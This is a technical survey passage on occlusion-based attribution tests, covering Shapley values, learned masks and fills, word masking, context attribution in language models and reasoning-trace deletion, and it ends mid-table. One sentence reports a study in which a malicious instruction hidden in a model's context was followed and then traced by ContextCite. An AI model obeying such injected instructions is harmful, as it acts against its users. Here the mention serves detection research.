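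The conditional Shapley value adds the steps one at a time, in both orders. With neither step known, the expected output is 0. Once either is known, the other must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. Whichever step comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each step ½, even though the model doesn't use step 1. Marginal Shapley values would be 0 and 1, as in the first row.

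### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of the same form to make a causal argument for marginal sampling. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world, so finding an input's effect requires setting it by intervention instead of just observing it. Observing that step 1 is 1 in the real world is evidence about step 2, but setting step 1 to 1 inside the computer doesn't change step 2. The tester should therefore sample the inputs that aren't held fixed from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the ones that are.

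SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, defined its scores by conditional expectations but computed marginal expectations as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues say that the marginal expectations were correct, and that attempts to improve on them by estimating the conditional distribution made the scores worse.

They also ran experiments on linear models, where they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional values did, both on artificial data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements. However, this definition already assumes the marginal answer. It gives 0 and 1 in the two-step example, so someone who thinks step 1 deserves credit for its information has no reason to accept it.

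Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the features, but conditional Shapley values still credited the other seven. This matters if, for example, someone wants to verify that a lending model doesn't use a protected attribute, because the model may appear to depend on the attribute even if it ignores it.

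They found a second problem when the conditional distribution comes directly from the data. If each value in an input occurs nowhere else in the dataset, fixing any one of them leaves only that input to sample from, and all features get equal Shapley values whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating similar values as matches avoids it, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be. The problem is extreme for video because no two clips share a frame. The only clip that matches the other 15 frames is the original, so conditionally replacing one frame at a time would put the original frame back and give every frame a score of zero.

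One argument for conditional sampling is that it gives the same scores to models that behave identically on real data, even if their formulas differ. In the two-step example, a model that reads step 1 gives the same output as one that reads step 2 on every input that can occur, yet marginal sampling gives them opposite scores. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how marginal sampling could hide discrimination. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 percent of people. The marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar.

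Whether this counts against marginal sampling depends on what the test is meant to answer. The new model probably no longer uses the entry for sex, so a value of zero correctly describes its mechanism. But other entries can reveal a person's sex, and the value does not show whether the predictions still differ between men and women for that reason.

Frye and colleagues make a stronger argument with a test of outlier detection. They generated points with 20 features. In 99 percent of the points, all features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the rest, the first five features were close to one of these values and the other 15 were close to the other. A detector learned to find these outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should rank the first five features highest. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two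 thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values had a far lower error rate.

The marginal values failed because mixing features from different points creates new outliers. A normal point whose features are all close to 0 becomes abnormal when some of them are replaced with values from a point whose features are close to 1. A model that detects edited video would have the same problem, since inserting a frame from another clip is an edit. But the conditional sampler had an unusual advantage, because the researchers knew the exact distribution and didn't have to estimate it.

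*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither marginal nor conditional sampling is right in general and recommends choosing according to the application. More recent papers on Shapley values often favour conditional sampling. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that marginal values overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the statistics of the data. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional version has become standard.

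That trend doesn't automatically carry over to frame replacement. Conditional Shapley values at least split the credit between equal steps, while conditional replacement of one step at a time credits neither. A tester who wants to know which frames the model uses should therefore start with marginal samples. Conditional samples are better for finding frames with information that the rest of the clip doesn't supply. Running both is most useful when they disagree. If a frame has a high marginal score and a low conditional one, the model may use the frame even though its neighbours predict it, or the model may only have reacted to a splice that no real clip contains.

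### Learning the mask and the fill

Sampling still leaves the tester to decide which frames to replace together. A learned mask makes that choice by optimisation, as in the search for frames to freeze by Mänttäri and colleagues. The same approach works with any fill b(t) in place of the previous frame. Instead of a small set of frames whose replacement destroys the prediction, the optimiser can also look for the smallest set that preserves it when the fill replaces everything else:

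minimise |f(x) − f(x′)| + λ Σ (1 − m(t))

Here x′ is the altered clip, the mask m(t) is again 0 for frames that stay and 1 for frames the fill replaces, and λ sets how strongly the optimiser favours a small set.

Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) learns such a mask for every measurement at every time step and pushes its values towards 0 or 1. In the tests by Leung and colleagues, it ranked the true cause of the delayed spike close to first on average, much better than FIT did. On the MIMIC-III mortality task, it came second to WinIT, with a fall in AUROC of 0.082.

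However, an almost binary mask ranks frames poorly because so many of its values are tied. On State, Dynamask had the highest area under the precision–recall curve (0.278) when straight lines joined the points of the curve. Without this interpolation, its area fell to 0.038, while the other methods' areas hardly changed. A learned mask is thus better at selecting a group of frames than at ordering the frames within it.

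The optimiser can learn the fill b as well as the mask. Enguehard's learned perturbations (2023) and ContraLSP (2024) both do this for time series. Learning the fill removes the need to choose between black frames, averages and samples. However, Janzing and colleagues mention that changes that look minor to people can make image classifiers fail spectacularly, and optimising the fill may produce such a change.

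Suppose a frame has 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the logit. Random changes of 0.05 per pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the logit by about 0.05. If every change instead has the sign that lowers the logit, the logit falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, which lowers a probability of 0.95 to about 0.11, although the frame looks almost the same. The optimiser's result would then make this frame look essential, even though the fill removed almost nothing and added a signal against the class.

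Searching for a set of frames that preserves the prediction can fail in the opposite direction. The fill may become a picture that the model classifies as "closing a cupboard", which makes all the original frames seem unnecessary. If the network that produces the fill takes the whole clip as input, it can also copy evidence from a masked frame (a form of information leakage).

Penalising unusual fills or restricting the optimiser to frames from a generator reduces these risks. A tester can also repeat the test using the final mask with a few fixed or sampled fills. If the chosen frames matter only with the optimised fill, the fill is probably responsible for the effect. The tester can also insert the optimised fill elsewhere in the clip. If it lowers the output just as much there, the original test provides little information about the frame that the fill replaced.

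### The cost and errors of a generator

Ten draws for each frame of a 16-frame clip take 161 runs, which is manageable. Small image patches require far more. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has 46,225 positions for a 10-by-10 patch, so ten draws at each position take more than 460,000 runs. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per picture, depending on the network.

Too few draws make the ranking noisy. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.20 across draws, the standard error of their average is about 0.12 with three draws and 0.06 with ten. Two frames whose scores differ by 0.03 could easily swap places in the next run. Leung and colleagues found that more than three draws hardly improved their results, but their generator predicted single measurements, and video frames can vary in many more ways.

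More draws don't correct an inaccurate generator. In the two-step example, the correct conditional draw for step 2 is 1. If the generator produces 0.7 on average, step 2 scores 0.3, and the whole score comes from the generator's error. If it ignores step 1 and produces 0 on average, step 2 scores 1, the same as with marginal sampling. A poor conditional generator can therefore give scores between those of correct conditional sampling and marginal sampling, and the tester can't tell from the scores how close they are to either.

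Frye and colleagues measured this kind of error by hiding random sets of features and estimating the model's output from the rest. They tried marginal samples, a learned generator, and a separate network trained to predict the model's output directly from the incomplete input. The table shows the mean squared difference from the model's output on the complete input:

| Data | Marginal samples | Learned generator | Direct prediction | Best possible |
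|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | Unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | Unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | Unknown |

Even the best possible estimate has some error, because the hidden features can affect the output in ways that can't be predicted from the rest. On the drug-use data, which has only ten yes-or-no features, the generator closed about half of the gap between marginal samples and the best possible result. Direct prediction closed 97 percent of it and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model. However, the tester has to train a new predictor for every model, while one generator can be used for all models that use the same data.

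A tester can run the same check on video by hiding frames in clips that weren't used to train the generator. Inspecting the generated frames also helps, but realistic frames can still be wrong. A generator that always shows the cupboard door half shut may produce convincing frames but never show the door staying open, which may be the case that would have changed the output.

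## Words and tokens: deleting, masking and resampling

Text has no equivalent of a black frame. A black image is still a valid picture, but no word is simply empty. A tester who wants to remove a word from a sentence has four main options:

- **Delete it.** Every later word moves up one position. The rest may be ungrammatical, or it may be a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.
- **Replace it with padding.** Developers use a padding token, often a vector of zeros, to bring short texts to the same length. The other words keep their positions, but padding in the middle of a sentence may never have occurred in the training data.
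- **Replace it with a mask token.** This token marks a hidden word in the training of models such as BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned to fill in hidden words. To a model without such training, it is just another unfamiliar symbol.
- **Replace it with a sampled word.** A language model proposes a word that fits the gap. The result looks like ordinary text, but the new word brings its own meaning.

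Suppose that a classifier gives the review "The film is not dull" a probability of 0.90 of being positive. These invented importance scores illustrate how the four options can differ:

| Word | Deleted | Padding | Mask token | Sampled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| not | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
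| dull | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Deleting "not" from "The film is not dull" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "dull" leaves the fragment "The film is not". Replacing each word with a padding token raises the scores of the three neutral words, because the unusual token disturbs this classifier in any position.

Sampling ranks "dull" first. Suppose the language model fills the gap in "The film is not ..." with "good" 50 percent of the time, "funny" 30 percent and "bad" 20 percent, and the classifier gives these versions 0.04, 0.10 and 0.80. The weighted average is 0.21, so "dull" scores 0.69. This score is high largely because "not good" is a complaint.

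The shift in positions matters most when position carries meaning. The models in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (Badger, 2022) read each row of a table as a string of characters. If a row lacks its first field and the string skips it, the digits of the next field take its place. Badger therefore gives every field a fixed number of characters and fills gaps with a placeholder or zeros. The two fills worked about equally well, but the models had trained on rows in that format.

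### Zeros and deletions in recurrent networks

Arras and colleagues set word vectors to zero instead of deleting words. They cite an experiment by Poerner and colleagues (2018) on predicting whether a verb is singular or plural, in which deletion gave worse explanations. In their own test on film reviews, they removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences in order of importance and measured the change in accuracy. Deleting the words and zeroing their vectors gave similar results. This test compared the two only as ways of checking a ranking, so it doesn't show which is better for producing one.

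A simpler task shows how badly zeros can fail. Arras and colleagues trained tiny LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence. Each step has two entries. At the two steps that matter, the first entry holds the number and the second is zero. At every other step, the first entry is zero and the second holds a random number that the network should ignore. They then zeroed one whole step at a time, with these average results over 50 networks per task:

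| | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first number with its score | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Correlation of the second number with its score | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Share of all importance on the two relevant steps | 99.8% | 25.4% |

For subtraction, the ideal values are 1, −1 and 100 percent. A gradient method came close to all three on the same networks, so the networks apparently did ignore the other steps on normal inputs. Arras and colleagues suggest that the networks handled a missing number poorly because they had always received two relevant numbers in training.

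That can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the importance fell on the other steps, and zeroing one of those leaves both numbers in place. The substitute is a likely cause. Every step in the training data has one non-zero entry, so an all-zero step never occurs there. The all-zero step also has the same second entry as the steps that matter, and a subtraction network has to track which of those came first.

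### Sampling the word or its surroundings

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, found a similar problem in ordinary sentences. A sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, while replacing it with the word "a" lowered it only to 0.977. On the log-odds scale Zintgraf and colleagues used for pictures, the padding result gives the comma a weight of evidence of about 2.5 bits, although the comma hardly affects the meaning.

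Their remedy is conditional sampling, except that they sum over all the words that could fill the gap instead of drawing a few:

p(y | x without word i) = Σ p(y | x with v at position i) · p(v | the other words)

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary, and BERT supplies the second factor. The mask token therefore goes only to BERT, which was trained with it, and the classifier receives a complete sentence. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but this barely changes the average because BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position.

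BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so trying them all would take 30,522 runs for each word of the review. Kim and colleagues skip the unlikely candidates. When they kept only those with a likelihood above 1 in 100,000, an average of 791 remained per position, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 left 33 candidates and gave a correlation of 0.993, which seems good enough for most purposes.

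Words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with padding. This difference is consistent with padding inflating scores but doesn't prove it, because a classifier may rely on words that people consider neutral, and conditional sampling hides this reliance if the words are easy to predict. The scores also depend on the language model. In one review, "film" scored 0.256 before Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and 0.007 afterwards.

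Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, vary the surrounding words instead. Their method, sampling and occlusion, still replaces the word or phrase p with padding, but it repeats the test in K different contexts:

I(p) = (1/K) · Σ [s(cₖ with p) − s(cₖ with padding)]

Here s is the model's raw score for a class, and cₖ is the sentence after a language model has rewritten the words near p. The experiments used 20 contexts and rewrote ten neighbouring words. In "The film is not dull", ordinary occlusion counts "dull" as support for a positive review, but across contexts such as "The story was rather dull", the word would probably count as evidence against one.

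To test the method on film reviews, Jin and colleagues compared word scores with the weights of a linear model and phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings. The correlations were:

| Model and unit | Ordinary occlusion | Sampling and occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, words | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| BERT, phrases | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| LSTM, words | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| LSTM, phrases | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The comparison for words favours sampling and occlusion, since a linear model gives each word the same weight regardless of the words around it. The results support using the method to measure what a word or phrase usually contributes. Ordinary occlusion is still the more direct test of why the classifier rated this particular film positively, because "dull" did make the rating more positive in that sentence.

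### Confident predictions on fragments

Kim and colleagues worry that unfamiliar text lowers a classifier's confidence and so inflates importance scores, but it can also have the opposite effect. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input, recalculating the scores each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They call this input reduction.

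One of their models answered questions about a paragraph. It correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, 2.3 words of a question remained, and the results were similar for questions about pictures.

When people saw the fragments, their score on questions about paragraphs fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76 to 41 percent. When they had to choose between these fragments and random ones of the same length, they chose each about equally often.

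A single round of leave-one-out reveals only part of this behaviour. In one example, a passage described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. Deleting "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" made it unanswerable, yet the model's confidence hardly changed. The low score for "Broncos" correctly reflects the word's small effect on the model's confidence, and it exposes a fault in the model. But some faults appear only after several deletions. In another question, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important, so a ranking for the full sentence may not hold even for a slightly shorter one.

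Feng and colleagues attribute the fragments to the models' overconfidence. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about such fragments, the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. Unfamiliar text can raise or lower a score, so testers can't correct for it by adjusting all scores by a fixed amount.

### Which passages produced an answer

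With large language models, the part being tested is often a sentence or passage from documents in the input. This is called context attribution. As in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the tester scores the model's original answer instead of generating a new one. Deleting whole sentences leaves the grammar of the others intact, although a "she" or "this" may lose what it refers to.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random selections of sentences and fit a linear model to the results, much as Mishra and colleagues did with segments of sound:

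logit(p) ≈ a + Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it doesn't. Each sentence has a 50% chance of staying, and the weight wᵢ is sentence i's score.

The fit penalises non-zero weights because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out needs 98 altered versions. The scores also differ slightly in meaning from leave-one-out scores, because each weight reflects a sentence's effect when about half of the others are missing.

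In tests with two small language models from 2024, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that they chose to delete text and could have used a placeholder instead. They also stress that a high score means a sentence influenced the answer, not that it supports the answer, so a sentence the model misread can rank first.

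More recent work still uses leave-one-out, at least as a point of comparison. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) calls it a reasonable choice when computation is limited but finds Shapley values more accurate and robust. *TracLLM* (2025) notes that sampled Shapley values are poor with few random orders and require a great deal of computation with many, especially for long contexts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) analyses how many model calls are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with a mathematical guarantee, provided the model is stable in a certain sense.

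*MaxShapley* (2025) warns that language models can pay too much attention to text near the edges of the context, so it shuffles the sources before each call. Deleting the first passage moves the second one to the edge, which can itself affect the score. The paper also found that several methods gave tiny scores to irrelevant sources even with random sampling switched off. For those methods, it sets scores below 0.05 to zero and rescales the rest.

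A low score can also mean that the model could produce the fact without any of the passages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) labels each passage by setting negative leave-one-out scores to zero and dividing each score by the total. It treats a passage as having supplied the information if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. If four passages score 2.0, 0.5, 0 and 0, their shares are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, so only the first meets the threshold of 0.25. Because the rule uses only shares, scores of 0.002, 0.0005, 0 and 0 give the same labels, even though deleting any of those passages makes almost no difference. A tester should therefore report the original scores too.

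### Sentences in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its reasoning trace, before it answers. Each sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Besides asking which sentence to remove, a tester therefore has to decide what happens to the later sentences, which the model wrote with the removed one in view:

| Test | Later sentences | What the score measures |
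|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | Stay as they are | What the sentence adds to the rest of the finished trace |
| Force an answer before and after the sentence | Missing | What the sentence adds if no further reasoning follows |
| Regenerate from the sentence onwards | New | The full effect, including the effect on later reasoning |

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this choice matters. A model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned, wrongly, that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19.

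Deleting only sentence 13 would probably leave the answer unchanged, because the later sentences still contain the whole conversion and its result. Forcing an answer immediately after sentence 13 also misses its importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model regenerate the rest, sentence 13 sharply raised the chance of a correct answer.

Their regeneration test samples 100 continuations that include the sentence and 100 that start just before it, then compares the final answers. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. If 70 continuations are correct with the sentence and 30 without it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the score is about 0.34. Since the model may write nearly the same sentence again, they discard continuations whose new sentence is too similar in meaning to the original.

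Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect. With regeneration, plans and expressions of doubt such as "Wait" mattered more, perhaps because a plan often determines which calculations follow. The sample is small. The results also may not carry over to problems that the model nearly always gets right, because the study used only problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time.

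Regeneration also takes far more compute. Testing every sentence in an average 144-sentence trace takes about 14,400 continuations, compared with 145 passes to delete each sentence in turn. Bogdan and colleagues also tried a more direct test. They left the text in place but blocked all attention to one sentence, then measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed only weakly with those from regeneration (an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences less than five apart). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects while regeneration includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

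Later work supports the concern about deleting single sentences. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), deleting or altering one step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps. Regeneration has a similar weakness, because the model may return to the same idea a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is.

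Many sentences may also come after the model has settled on an answer. To find that point, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the trace after each sentence, forces an answer, and records when the model becomes confident in the answer it gives after the full trace. Bogdan and colleagues excluded the part of each trace where more than 98 percent of continuations gave the same answer.

The end of a trace can also distort a deletion test. If the last sentence is "The answer is 19", the model can copy the number, and every earlier step will look unnecessary. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests for this by removing the closing sentence and checking whether the earlier steps become more important. In another test, with 500 examples, it keeps the correct steps but changes the number in the closing sentence, so that copying and calculating lead to different answers. Anyone deleting steps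 from a trace should remove such a closing sentence first.

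## Why redundant and interacting frames mislead the test

Leave-one-out scores can mislead even when the substitute is ideal. Suppose that a clip has two frames, each a single number, that both frames equal 1, and that the substitute is 0. The maximum model outputs the larger of the two values, so either frame is enough for it. The product model multiplies them, so it needs both:

| Frames left in place | Maximum model | Product model |
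|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only frame 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only frame 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the maximum model, replacing either frame alone leaves the output at 1, so both frames score 0, although replacing both would lower the output to 0. In the product model, replacing either frame lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both frames score 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. Each score correctly measures the effect of one replacement, but the scores are not shares of the output.

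The archery clip, which shows the bow in frames 12 and 13, behaves like the maximum model. The cupboard clip behaves like the product model if the classifier needs one frame with the door open and another with it shut.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network to illustrate the maximum model's problem. The network's output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient is also zero there, so using it to estimate the occlusion scores doesn't help.

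### The Shapley value of a frame

The Shapley value avoids both errors by also testing each frame when others are missing. Let K be a set of frames that stay in the clip, |K| the number of frames in it, and v(K) the model's output when the substitute replaces all the others. For a clip of n frames, the Shapley value of frame i is

φᵢ = Σ [|K|! · (n − |K| − 1)! / n!] · [v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)]

The sum runs over every set K that doesn't contain frame i. The second bracket is the change in output when frame i joins the frames in K. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the frames in K come before frame i if the frames join in a random order.

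With two frames, K is either empty or contains only the other frame, and each case has a weight of ½. The value of frame 1 is therefore

- maximum model: ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½
- product model: ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½

Frame 2 gets the same value by symmetry. Shapley values add up to the output on the full clip minus the output with every frame replaced, a difference of 1 in both models.

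The drawback is that an exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of frames. A clip of n frames takes 2ⁿ evaluations, which is 65,536 for 16 frames and about 4.3 billion for 32. At a hundredth of a second per evaluation, the 16-frame clip would take 11 minutes and the 32-frame clip more than a year. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than 20 features.

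Testers can instead average over a random sample of orders, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

Shrikumar and colleagues offer a much faster approximation, DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass but requires access to the network's weights. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. In their example network, with zeros as the reference, it gives each input half the credit. Like the product, the minimum of two inputs depends on both, but DeepLIFT's simpler version wrongly gives all the credit to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule, RevealCancel, for such cases.

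### What equal shares hide

Both toy models give each frame a Shapley value of ½, so the value doesn't show whether either frame is enough alone or both are necessary. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes this point with two identical AI models in place of frames. Each model achieves a value of 1 alone, and the two together also achieve 1. Either is therefore completely redundant while the other remains, yet both get positive Shapley values.

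A tester can distinguish the two cases by measuring the interaction between the frames:

J = v(both) − v(only frame 1) − v(only frame 2) + v(neither)

J is −1 for the maximum model and +1 for the product model. A negative J indicates redundancy, and a positive J means the frames do more together than separately. In a two-frame clip, each leave-one-out score equals the frame's Shapley value plus J/2, so the score is too low for the maximum model and too high for the product model.

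In a longer clip, the tester can calculate J for any pair of frames while leaving the other frames in place. Leave-one-out already supplies three of the four outputs, so testing all 120 pairs in a 16-frame clip takes only 120 extra runs. But if three frames show the bow, J is zero for any two of them, because the third still supports the prediction.

Redundancy also affects rankings based on Shapley values. Suppose that 0.60 of a classifier's output comes from a bow, visible in four frames of which any one is enough. Another 0.30 comes from a target that is visible in only one frame:

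| Method | Each frame with the bow | The frame with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value, bow frames as one group | 0.60 for the group | 0.30 |

The target frame comes first in both frame rankings, although the bow contributes twice as much to the output. Only the grouped version shows the bow's larger contribution.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also treats this splitting of credit as a fault, but its solution is to give copies less credit. Its method, RISE (not the image method of the same name), credits each part of a language model's input only for what the rest of the input doesn't supply. These scores help show which passages could be deleted, but they are misleading if the question is whether an answer relied on a fact that several passages state. The paper also found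 that removing the question from the input disrupts a model's answer regardless of the evidence, so an occlusion test may give the question nearly all the credit.

### Interaction between independent frames

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single set, because it measures what a part adds only when all the other parts are present. They call this estimate "unbiased" when the replaced features are independent of the others, and biased otherwise.

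The maximum model is a counterexample. Let each frame be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. If both happen to be 1, leave-one-out still gives frame 1 a score of 0, and its Shapley value is still ½. Drawing the substitute at random or averaging over clips doesn't remove the difference:

| Maximum model with independent frames | Leave-one-out, frame 1 | Shapley value, frame 1 |
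|---|---|---|
| Both frames are 1, substitute 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both frames are 1, random substitutes | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average over all four possible clips, substitute 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The other half of the claim is also false. If the model adds the two frames and the substitute is 0, leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree exactly, even if the frames are always equal and therefore completely dependent. Their agreement depends on whether the effects of the frames add up in the model. Elsewhere in their paper, Sarpong and Commey correctly give Shapley values of ½ and ½ for the product model, while occlusion gives 1 and 1.

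Dependence still matters in practice because it makes redundancy common. Neighbouring video frames usually show nearly the same thing, so if a model needs only one frame that shows the bow, several will often be available.

### Masking every copy of a fact

Redundancy is easier to study in documents than in video, because people can look for copies of a fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions about long documents with text, charts and tables in *One Fact, Many Places*. They recorded every place that establishes each fact needed to answer a question. In one of their two benchmarks, 19.5 percent of the test questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the location that the benchmark lists as correct. A typical copy was a sentence restating a value from a chart. Copies affected 54 percent of questions about financial reports and 4 percent of those about tutorial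 slides.

They then took questions with copies that a model had answered correctly, and masked either the listed location or every known copy. The table shows how often the answer stayed correct:

| Model | Questions | Listed location masked | Every known copy masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
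| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

The differences range from 41 to 56 percentage points. In those cases, masking one location would suggest that the answer didn't depend on the document, although it depended on the fact. When a fact appeared only once, masking it left 11 to 33 percent of answers correct.

The samples are small, and a language model (Claude) did the original annotation. Two people checked 60 of the questions. In each benchmark, they found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free. Missed copies may therefore explain some of the answers that stayed correct after masking. Models may also have known or guessed some answers.

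Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that testers often confuse: whether the answer depends on a particular region, whether it depends on the fact, and which copy of the fact the model read. Masking one region tests the first, and masking every copy tests the second, but neither shows which copy the model read. Similarly, replacing both frames that contain the bow can show that the classifier needs the bow, but not whether it used frame 12 or frame 13.

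Masking every copy requires finding the copies first. Yuan and colleagues automated the search, and masking the copies it found closed 78 percent of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated copy. Simply masking every place where a key phrase or number appeared reduced correct answers at least as much, but covered three times the area. A video tester could similarly group frames that look alike, including frames from different parts of the clip, and replace each group as a whole.

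### Two ultrasound frames or all 32

The number of frames a tester replaces can reverse the conclusion of a test. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) studied networks that estimate the ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart. The ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Each clip has 32 frames. Experts have traced the ventricle's outline in two of them, one showing it at its fullest and the other at its emptiest.

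To test whether a network depends on the ventricle, they divided the picture into a 7-by-7 grid and selected the cells with more than 20 percent of their area inside the tracing. They filled these cells with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound image. This fill is meant to destroy the ventricle's structure while keeping ordinary ultrasound brightness.

Any fill disturbs the picture, so Han and Kim also used a control region, an equal number of cells from elsewhere that they filled in the same way. Their dependence score is the difference between the two effects:

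u = |EF(ventricle replaced) − EF(original)| − |EF(control replaced) − EF(original)|

EF is the predicted ejection fraction. If the original prediction is 60 percent, and replacing the ventricle with the fill lowers it to 48 percent while replacing the control region lowers it to 57 percent, then u is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points.

The random fill and control region make u vary from run to run. To measure how much, they calculated u for each clip in two separate batches, A and B, of three random draws each. The reliability of the combined result is

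λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2)

Random errors in one batch are unrelated to those in the other, so the covariance reflects only the real differences between clips. Suppose these differences have a variance of 9 and the random error in each batch has a variance of 1. The covariance is then 9, the variance of the average is 9.5, and λ is about 0.95.

Han and Kim report reliabilities of 0.899, 0.957 and 0.981 for three versions of the test. The lowest is hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 they report between batches. If the two batches varied by similar amounts, a reliability of 0.899 would imply a correlation of about 0.82. Still, based on all these figures, repeating the test would probably give similar scores. High reliability doesn't show that the fill is neutral, because a fill that distorts the same clips in the same way every time would also produce it.

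The main results compare VideoMAE, a transformer, with R(2+1)D, a convolutional network. The last column gives the share of clips in which the prediction hardly moved. For those clips, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the other areas that a standard attribution map marked as important had much effect:

| Model and frames replaced | Effect of ventricle ÷ effect of control | Prediction hardly moved |
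|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, the two traced frames | 0.95 | 95% |
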